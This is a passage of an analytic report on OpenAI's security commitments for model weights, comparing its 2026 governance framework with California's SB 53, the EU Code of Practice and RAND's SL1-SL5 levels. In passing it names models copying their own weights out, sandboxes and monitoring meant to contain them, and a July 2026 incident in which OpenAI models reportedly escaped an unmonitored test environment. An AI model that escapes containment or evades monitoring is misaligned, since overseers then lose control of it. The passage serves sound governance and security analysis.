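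At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* hinted at how the company might set future thresholds. It proposed that AI developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested basing these mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It called perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ.

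OpenAI proposes these standards for the whole industry and doesn't present them as a draft of its own framework. If OpenAI did add the idea to its framework, a model's general ability could trigger stronger security before anyone had shown that the model could hack or help make a weapon, which would give OpenAI more warning. But a perplexity score doesn't identify who would want to steal the model or what they could do with it, so OpenAI would still need another way to define its security requirements. The company proposed that the conditions for passing the first threshold focus on how reliably people can monitor a model, and its statement proposes nothing about protecting the model's weights.

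## The 2026 governance framework written for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a twenty-page document about how the company complies with new laws on advanced AI. One of these laws, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), took effect at the start of the year and requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under the act.

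The document also serves as the public summary of a framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give European regulators their unredacted framework, so the regulators should have a fuller text than the public does.

OpenAI writes that the governance framework and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices. The Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. Under it, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one for severe harm in version 2 of the Preparedness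 Framework. The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which version 2 doesn't track as categories.

### Three tiers of capability

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyber offence and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

| | Cyber offence | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with attacks that use known methods | Minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
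| Tier 2 | Substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Tier 3 | Finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help |

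Tier 3 repeats the Critical thresholds of version 2 almost word for word. Tier 2 in CBRN repeats the High threshold for biology, including its comparison with the tools available in 2021. Tier 2 in cyber offence also follows the High threshold, but adds that the help goes to small organisations. Tier 1, which covers models below High, is the only new tier.

The CBRN category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but its upper tiers cover only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Loss of control also has three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, and harmful manipulation has no tiers.

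### The security measures

OpenAI's two-page section on security describes a programme to protect model weights, training data and customer data. The programme is aligned with ISO 27001 and three related standards on cloud security and privacy. The section also gives a "non-exhaustive" list of measures in four groups.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Unreleased model weights | Encryption at rest and in transit; continuous monitoring; access controls, such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging; access controls and inspections at the buildings that house the servers |
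| Interfaces that give access to the weights | Access only for authorised staff; regular reviews of access; rate limits; monitoring; possibly monitoring and logging of how staff are granted access |
| Insider threats | Screening and regular training of employees and contractors; monitoring for unusual activity; sandboxes for running models; restricted outgoing connections by default |
| Security assurance | Internal and external assessments, including red-teaming, penetration tests, vulnerability scans, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification; vulnerability disclosure programmes; incident response at all hours |

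None of these measures varies by tier. On paper, a model that can break into hardened systems by itself gets the same protection against theft as one that is no more useful to a hacker than a search engine. The security section doesn't mention the tiers, and the closest it comes to grading is a sentence about a "risk-based approach" to allocating resources. OpenAI uses the tiers to help decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

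One advantage of the list's lack of grading is that OpenAI doesn't have to test a model and rate it High before the measures apply.

The new list also fills some of the gaps in Appendix C.3, the High security standard. It explicitly covers model weights, restricts outgoing connections and includes approval by more than one person, whereas C.3 has only "may require additional approvals". It also includes ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, while in C.3 OpenAI promises only to align with those standards.

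But the governance framework omits much of C.3, including threat models, zero trust, separation of duties, change management, secure software development, supply chain checks and the public summary of security findings. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn these promises, since C.3 still applies under the Preparedness Framework, but a regulator who reads only the governance framework wouldn't find them.

The list in C.3 also says that OpenAI "will require" the listed practices, whereas the one in the governance framework mostly describes what the company already does. In an ordinary company policy, a description would be weaker than a promise, but California's law reduces the difference by requiring a developer to comply with the framework it publishes.

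### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its framework rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

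The Act sets no minimum for those practices. A developer doesn't have to encrypt anything, name an attacker or give more dangerous models stronger protection. It may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

OpenAI's text easily meets this standard for the transfer of weights. Encryption, multiple approvals, logs and restricted connections are recognisable practices against theft. OpenAI is much less specific about modification. Someone who could alter a model's weights might plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user types a certain phrase. Access controls would make this harder, but OpenAI doesn't describe any check that would reveal whether the weights had changed.

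The Act doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that it covers any weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers can use through OpenAI's servers. A narrower reading, limited to models that aren't yet on sale, would exclude Astra once it went on sale, when it would be most useful to a thief.

It is also unclear whether a model that copies its own weights counts as an "internal party". Another part of the Act requires developers to describe how they manage the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use, so the Act probably covers self-exfiltration somewhere.

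A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied Astra's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, OpenAI wouldn't have to report the theft under this rule. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this kind of narrowing, to incidents that cause harm, among the changes to the bill.

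### What the EU Code asks for

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set more demanding security requirements. Under the Code, a company must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include at least two kinds of attacker:

- **Non-state external threats.** These are attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.
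- **Insider threats.** These include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that try to copy themselves out.

The company must also add any other attackers it expects, based on its models' current and expected capabilities. A company with a model like Astra would find it hard to justify leaving out foreign intelligence services, although the Code doesn't name them in this requirement.

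OpenAI names no outside attacker in the governance framework. It writes that its measures serve "the goals described above", which are to protect its assets and keep them confidential, intact and available. A Security Goal is meant to specify who should be unable to steal the weights, but these goals don't.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken the Code, because it may have named its attackers in a confidential report. A company must describe its Security Goal for each model in a report to the EU's AI Office, and explain how its defences meet the goal. The Code suggests drawing on guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights for that explanation. The public gets only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce risk. Still, OpenAI could have published the Code's two minimum categories without helping a thief, since anyone can already read them.

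The Code also lists specific measures, many of which a company may replace with alternatives that achieve the same purpose. OpenAI's four groups closely match four of the Code's five headings, but OpenAI's measures are often less specific.

| Purpose | Measure in the Code | OpenAI's public text |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and locations that store them | No register mentioned |
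| Prevent unauthorised copying | Alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device | Continuous monitoring |
| Protect stored weights | At least 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip | Encryption of unspecified strength |
| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, and hardware that shields data during processing where appropriate | Neither mentioned |
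| Limit access | Explicit authorisation, checked at least every six months | Authorised staff, with "regular" reviews |
| Slow down exfiltration | Methods such as limits on the rate of output | Rate limits |
| Prevent self-exfiltration | Sandboxes | Sandboxes and restricted outgoing connections |
| Test defences against insiders | Periodic integrity tests of staff | Screening, training and monitoring, but no such tests |

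An auditor could use the Code's list to check whether a register is missing or an access review is overdue. OpenAI's public text would help less, except on sandboxes and outgoing connections, where it is at least as specific as the Code.

The Code also requires a company's framework to describe, at a high level, the safety and security measures the company would need at each tier. OpenAI's public document includes tiers and measures but doesn't connect them, though the full version may.

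The Code requires a company's tiers to include at least one that the model in question hasn't reached. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Tier 3, the top tier, has the same definition as Critical, so Astra should be in it. Unless the confidential version has a Tier 4, OpenAI's cyber scale no longer meets this requirement.

### What a regulator can enforce

Under California's Act, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

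Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the same Assembly analysis. For the smallest company covered by the framework rules, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for OpenAI it is a far smaller share. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long-running failure might cost a company $1 million or many times that.

European penalties can be much larger. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, but not for breaking the Code. Following the Code helps a company show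 that it complies with the Act, but isn't conclusive proof. The Code's incident rules are also stricter than California's, since a company must report the theft of weights within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt.

Legal force makes OpenAI's exact wording more important. If an investigator found that one engineer could copy unreleased weights without anyone else's approval, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI had broken its framework, which includes multi-party approval. OpenAI could reply that it had listed multi-party approval only as an example of an access control. It could hardly break its statement that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", since "may" requires neither. A developer that writes precise rules takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones, unless regulators insist on detail. Ziosi (2026),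 in *Trust but Verify*, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the Act.

Which document the law covers also affects what can be enforced. In February 2026, before the governance framework existed, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the Act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the group believed the Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation. Since May, OpenAI has been able to argue that only the governance framework counts. If that argument succeeded, the sixteen practices in C.3 and the promise to halt development at Critical might not be enforceable under the duty to comply, but the ban on false statements would still apply to what OpenAI says about them.

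In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the Act at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. The complaint is weak on cybersecurity, because Astra's Critical rating conveys the same information as Tier 3. It is stronger on loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a category. OpenAI's promise to use tiers applies only "where appropriate and practicable", but the Act requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. A proven violation wouldn't affect the security of the weights, because no security measure depends on a tier.

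The July breakout raises a more direct question about two security claims OpenAI made in May, that its environments were "continuously monitored" and that it ran models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. The sandbox failed, but that isn't necessarily a breach. The monitoring claim is harder to defend, because Constantin reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI might reply that it was monitoring the network and not the model's behaviour, or that the claim doesn't cover test environments.

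California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law but doesn't mention the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Bonta alleges that OpenAI didn't adequately secure and monitor its tests. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

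OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the Act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models can't get around internal controls. Both proposals concern containing models, and Engadget reports no request for minimum protections against the theft of weights.

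## How the requirements compare with the RAND security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework before this report and version 2 the year after it. Neither version names any of these levels, so any claim about which level OpenAI's requirements reach is an inference from their wording.

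RAND said that policies like OpenAI's had not yet "defined concrete plans for security measures", and suggested that companies consider its security levels as a rough blueprint.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior staff from frontier AI companies. With their help, it sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them and by what the attackers start with. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted the definitions unchanged.

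| Class | People and time | Budget | Advantages at the start | Examples | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
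| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each class describes a type of operation, so the same group can appear in more than one. When a capable gang sends the same phishing email to thousands of companies, the operation is class 2, but when it spends months on a single target, the operation is class 3.

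Class 3 covers attackers as different as ransomware gangs and disgruntled researchers. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than the gang, but starts with a password and perhaps a senior position. RAND groups them because a company has to invest about as much to stop one as the other, although it needs partly different measures.

RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than a hundred class 4 attacks a year. Class 5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to them.

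### From attacks to defences

RAND then listed 38 ways to steal a company's model weights, grouped into nine categories. Some are routine, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing an employee, placing a spy among the job candidates or breaking in with guns. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs only $180. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets.

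The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, against an average technology company with basic security. RAND first put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. For example, eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for class 4 or 5, so a company needs defences against them only if it is worried about states. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly so that defences would overlap in case one failed.

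For each security level, RAND gives a list of minimum measures, which it calls a benchmark. A system at one level also needs every measure from the levels below it, and many measures become stricter at higher levels.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Mostly in a commercial cloud, with encryption | Only on servers, with controls on stray copies | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on output |
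| Deadline for software updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days on personal devices, 21 days on production systems | For critical updates, 2 days on personal devices and 7 on production systems | At least as strict as SL3 |
| Zero trust, on a US government agency's scale | "Traditional" | "Initial" | "Advanced" | "Optimal" |
| Insiders | Not covered | Not covered | Insider-threat programme | Advanced programme, with occasional integrity tests of staff |
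| Independent layers of defence | No number | No number | Two | Four |

SL5 requires eight independent security layers and complete isolation of the weights from outside networks, except for copies in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Working with weights that nobody can copy

At SL3, even authorised researchers can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. But researchers still need to run the model, retrain it and study it. RAND suggests three arrangements:

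- **Approved functions.** Researchers use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. One function might accept text and return text, for example, without ever revealing a weight.
- **A slow exit.** Researchers run whatever code they like on the server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much data can come out. One of RAND's examples is 400 kilobytes an hour.
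- **A sealed room.** Researchers work freely with the weights on a computer that has no outside connections, in a room that nobody can enter or leave with a storage device.

At 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need about 285 years to copy one terabyte. RAND warns that the useful part of a model may be much smaller than the whole file, because a thief could store each number less precisely or take only some sections of the model. It advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, copying would still take about 28 years. Several researchers with separate allowances could conspire to split the copying, so RAND would also cap the number of accounts.

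RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits the number of people with access, allowing at most 100 to use the slow exit, 50 to use the sealed room and 20 to copy the weights. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. They also argued heatedly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and disruptive.

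The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while a computer is processing it. It would protect a running model, which ordinary encryption leaves exposed. RAND puts confidential computing at SL4. In mid-2024, RAND thought the technique wasn't ready for production but could be in the near term.

### Appendix C.3 beside the benchmarks

The table below compares ten measures from RAND's benchmarks with Appendix C.3, OpenAI's High security standard.

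| Level | Measure in RAND's benchmark | In C.3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights stay on servers, with controls on stray copies | Omitted | C.3 has no rule on where weights may be |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and tries to break in | Implied | OpenAI promises outside audits and penetration tests, but not that outsiders will do the penetration tests |
| SL2 | Qualified staff are available at all hours to respond to a breach | Stated | On-call staff work around the clock |
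| SL3 | Weights stay in a few centrally managed locations | Omitted | C.3 has no rule on the number of copies |
| SL3 | Hardened interfaces prevent authorised users from copying weights | Omitted | C.3 limits who has access, but not what they can do with it |
| SL3 | At least two people approve changes to sensitive code | Stated | Several people approve changes to critical infrastructure |
| SL3 | The company has an insider-threat programme | Implied | Threat models cover insiders, and OpenAI separates duties |
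| SL3 | Two independent layers protect the weights | Implied | OpenAI promises several barriers, but not that they will be independent |
| SL4 | Confidential computing protects weights in use | Omitted | OpenAI promises encryption, but not during processing |
| SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | Omitted | "Network segmentation and controls" need not include a limit |

The five omitted measures all govern the weights: where they are kept, what authorised people can do with them and how quickly they could be transferred out. The other five would suit almost any company with valuable secrets. Comparing a different set of measures would change the count, since C.3 also includes bug bounties and secure software development, which are both in the SL2 benchmark. But C.3 seems to include few, if any, measures specific to weights.

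Some of OpenAI's wording fits almost any level. OpenAI promises to embrace zero trust, which RAND includes in increasingly demanding forms from SL1 to SL4. It also promises "consistent patching", which could mean installing every update within two days or after three weeks.

The text alone supports roughly SL2. RAND describes that level as mainly the fundamentals and the latest industry best practices, applied everywhere without blind spots, and C.3 covers most of the same ground. On a strict reading, C.3 falls short of SL2 because it contains neither of SL2's basic rules on storing weights. But RAND accepts that a company might reach the same security by slightly different means, and OpenAI's general rules on access could cover stray copies of the weights if its staff applied them that way.

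OpenAI's stated aim is higher than SL2 because it says its practices should protect against internal as well as external adversaries. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Meeting the aim in C.3 would require something like SL3, including the hardened interfaces, which make it much harder for a trusted researcher to steal the weights.

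C.3 also mentions the FedRAMP programme for cloud services, but OpenAI doesn't specify a grade or commit to applying it to the systems that hold weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's High grade. Even if OpenAI committed to that grade for those systems, this alone wouldn't bring them to SL4. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, because a thief needs only one route to the weights, such as a forgotten copy on an old research server.

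### What OpenAI's other commitments add

The governance framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators in May 2026 would improve several rows of the table. Its measures against insiders amount to most of an insider-threat programme. It also includes rate limits and restricted outgoing connections, but gives no figures for them, so it's impossible to tell how long they would delay a thief. The framework still has no rule on how many copies of the weights can exist or how many people can access them, and it doesn't mention confidential computing. Together with C.3, it supports a level between SL2 and SL3.

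The minimum outside attacker in the European Union's Code of Practice matches RAND's class 3, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. The Code also covers insiders, as RAND does, and models that try to copy themselves out, which RAND doesn't count among its attackers. A company that follows the Code therefore has to aim for about SL3, whether or not it uses that name. If OpenAI is meeting its commitments under the Code, its confidential security goal should be at least that high, which is higher than anything a reader could infer from C.3.

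OpenAI's security could be better than any of these texts describes. The 2025 press reports described stricter controls than C.3 requires. After July 2026, OpenAI cut its research clusters off from the internet, which resembles RAND's isolated storage at SL4, although it did so mainly to contain its own models. A company may also have hardened interfaces without writing about them.

OpenAI's security in practice could also be worse than its policy suggests, because staff may not follow the policy. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that the company had believed was isolated. Some of the measures that RAND considers most important, such as finding every copy of the weights, are tedious, and a fast-moving research company could easily neglect them. To place OpenAI's practice on RAND's scale with any confidence, an assessor would have to count the copies, check who can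 open them and try to steal one.

### "Relevant actors" as a rough equivalent

OpenAI came closer to RAND's method in its two 2023 scenarios than it does in C.3, because it started with the "relevant actors" who might steal a model and then worked out the defences needed against them.

The foreign disinformation groups in the persuasion scenario would probably belong in RAND's class 2, because OpenAI describes such groups as low-level actors. They would probably belong in class 3 if they had large staffs and spent months targeting OpenAI specifically. The scenario therefore implies a target of SL2 or SL3.

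The cybersecurity scenario implies a much higher security level. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in any software would interest every major intelligence service, so "all newly relevant actors" should include RAND's classes 4 and 5. On this reading, the 2023 scenarios imply a rising scale of security, which the binding baseline lacks.

The parallel is only partial, because OpenAI considered who would want the model, while RAND bases its levels on what an attacker can do. A company that concluded a biology model would attract terrorists, for example, would still have to judge how capable they are before choosing a level. RAND doesn't assess who would want a model, and writes that its levels don't by themselves imply how much security any particular model needs.

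### Changes to the scale since 2024

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's scale to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They keep the levels for weights, relabeled WSL1 to WSL5, and add a parallel set for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. A company could choose different levels for the two, such as WSL4 and ISL2 if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights.

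Algorithmic insights are valuable enough to justify the effort of protecting them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Insights are also much harder to guard than weights, since an employee can give one away in a conversation at a conference. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it.

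OpenAI's 2023 text met this standard rather well, since its compartmentalisation measure covered algorithmic secrets as well as weights. C.3 has a general rule that access should depend on an employee's need to know, but no rule specifically for research secrets. This omission is strange because C.3 also covers High capability in AI self-improvement, where a thief might want the research methods as much as the model.

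The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name from RAND's top level and is the first revision of a set of requirements for AI data centres. RAND offered its benchmarks only for information and insisted that they weren't a standard. A detailed SL5 standard would make it easier for companies to promise that level of security and for auditors to check that they provide it.

Attackers have changed more than the RAND security levels have. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on hacking tasks and found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking ability much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants struggled with the tasks even with AI help, and the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

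RAND's classes still apply when attackers use AI agents, because RAND defines them by comparison with human effort. An amateur whose AI agent does the work of ten professionals is running something like a class 3 operation, regardless of cost. But there may now be far more attackers in the higher classes than in 2024, and the experts' feasibility scores are out of date for at least some attacks. RAND expected this and described the scores as estimates of what was feasible at the time. The same list of measures may therefore give less protection than it did two years ago. A company that says it meets SL3 should make clear whether it means that it has implemented the 2024 list or that it can stop a criminal syndicate today.

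### Whether OpenAI should name a level

OpenAI has some good reasons not to define its requirements by RAND's security levels. RAND writes that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a company that claimed SL3 would have no official certificate to show for it. The meaning of the higher levels is also disputed, so two companies could both promise SL4 and mean quite different things. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a class 5 operation.

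Naming a RAND level would also have the usual drawbacks of precise wording. Staff may follow the list of requirements and lose sight of the threat, and a missed target could lead to legal claims.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for not naming a RAND level. The levels are already public, and naming one as a target would reveal no details of how OpenAI meets it, such as which interface researchers use, where copies of the model weights are kept or who can approve new copies. OpenAI could also name a target and a deadline without disclosing whether it had met the target.

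Announcing a low target might encourage some attackers. If OpenAI announced SL2 for its High models, a criminal syndicate would learn that the company wasn't planning to stop it. But the announcement would probably embarrass OpenAI into aiming higher, and it would matter a great deal to governments and to people whom a stolen model could harm.

Naming a target level would be useful even without a certificate. In C.3 OpenAI already promises that outside auditors will check its controls for "robustness against identified threats", but OpenAI identifies those threats itself, in documents that the public can't see. If the framework named SL3, the auditors would know to consider ten professionals with a million dollars, as well as a disgruntled senior researcher. They might still disagree about whether the defences were good enough, but they would all be judging them against the same attackers.

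An explicit mapping could be very short. For example, OpenAI could commit to protecting the weights of every High model to at least SL3 from the moment it expects the model to reach High. It could add that its own measures may differ from RAND's list if outside auditors agree that those measures stop the same attackers. Its engineers could then choose the defences and change them as attacks change. If OpenAI didn't want to depend on RAND's labels, it could describe the attackers directly, as the European Code does.

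Choosing a level for Critical models would be harder. A state might well consider a model like Astra worth a class 5 operation, and customers reach Astra over the internet. In 2024 RAND didn't believe that standard methods and off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. If OpenAI made SL5 its Critical standard, it might have to keep such models off the market until somebody developed better defences. If it chose SL4, it would be conceding that the most capable states might be able to steal them. A government would want to know about that risk before deciding whether to help protect the weights.

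## How outside reviewers judged the requirements

Two writers reviewed version 2 of the framework soon after it came out in April 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, found it better organised than the 2023 text and thought OpenAI was thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it was on balance a step backwards. Both were unimpressed by the security controls.

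### Two close readings

Stein-Perlman called the High standard "super vague", but he was writing about the safeguards against misuse and misalignment, not the security requirements. Version 2 requires these safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. He pointed out that this would be the right requirement at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify what is needed at High in particular. OpenAI also doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. One company might accept a monitoring system that catches most of its testers' attempts, another might insist on a system that nobody has beaten in a thousand hours, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

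He had a different complaint about Appendix C.3, the High security standard. He thought the practices were sensible, but that nobody can work out how secure a company is from principles such as zero trust and least privilege. He mostly wanted accountability instead. He asked for outside audits with visible results or, failing that, penetration test results, which could be as simple as a statement that competent testers had tried a certain attack and failed. He wanted OpenAI to report its security incidents, which he said it had declined to do in the past. He also wanted it to state which attackers it expects to stop and which it doesn't, an idea he took from the policy of Anthropic, a rival developer.

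Stein-Perlman was fairly relaxed about customers misusing models for biology and hacking through OpenAI's servers, because the company can withdraw a model if people are clearly misusing it. It can't withdraw a stolen copy, so his view depends on the security controls that he found impossible to evaluate.

Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should already have had most or all of the C.3 practices in place, since they were the minimum for building the models it was then working on. He thought OpenAI needed them before there was a model to steal and shouldn't wait for tests to show what the model could do. He had made the same criticism of Google. He also noted that the framework required only security for models rated High in self-improvement, so with the C.3 practices in place, OpenAI could sell public access to anything short of a superhuman AI researcher.

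He was blunter about Critical models, saying he knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate and that he wanted OpenAI to admit it if the company agreed. He also doubted that Critical capability was as far away as OpenAI seemed to assume, and OpenAI's rating of Astra in September 2026 showed he was right.

Mowshowitz also judged that every precaution in version 2 made commercial sense for OpenAI anyway. This fits C.3, because any company would want to keep its most expensive files from being stolen. It is harder to apply to OpenAI's conduct in 2026, when the company paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

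### Whether the revision raised the marks

No reviewer appears to have scored both versions by the same method, so the comparison has to rest mostly on written opinions.

Reviewers received the 2023 version more warmly. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz wrote that it had exceeded his expectations, though he found it very vague in several places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* listed improvements over Anthropic's policy, including OpenAI's aim to repeat its safety tests whenever effective computing power doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. The reviewer cited evidence that new abilities can emerge fully within a fivefold increase, so a developer that tests at every fourfold step might miss most of the change.

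Version 2 dropped the set interval for testing models, which an early reviewer had praised, and generally requires the tests only before deployment. The timing matters for security because OpenAI can't apply the High security standard to a model until it knows, or suspects, that the model has High capability.

Stein-Perlman also regretted that OpenAI said so little about forecasting in version 2. He suggested a safety buffer to allow for abilities that the tests fail to reveal, so that a company treats a model as dangerous slightly before its results prove it. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent, three months later, was close to this suggestion.

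In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results, but Stein-Perlman said it had ignored that promise. In version 2, it promises outside testing only where it thinks a deployment warrants it, which he called weaker but more honest. Outside checks on security became stronger, however, because C.3 introduced third-party audits of the security controls. Readers who care mainly about theft therefore have some reason to rate the revision higher than Mowshowitz did.

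### Scores from SaferAI's criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has produced the most detailed scores. In July 2025 it rated companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025), and OpenAI scored 33%. SaferAI had also rated the companies in October 2024, when the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework was in force, but that rating covered system cards and research papers as well as the frameworks. A change in OpenAI's score between the two rounds could therefore reflect only the change of method.

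The full analysis, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It scored twelve companies on the same number of criteria, drawing the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded as "we will". One or two researchers gave the first scores and two more checked them for consistency.

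OpenAI again scored 33% overall, just behind Anthropic's 34% and well above the median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so 33% is poor only by the standards of much older industries.

| What the criterion asks about security | OpenAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company describe its measures against theft of the model? | 40% | 74% (Amazon) |
| Does it state what those measures must achieve? | 10% | 90% (G42) |
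| Does it show that the measures are good enough? | 25% | 50% (Amazon) |
| Do outsiders verify that they are good enough? | 25% | 25% (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Do outsiders vet the way it monitors its controls? | 50% | 50% (OpenAI) |

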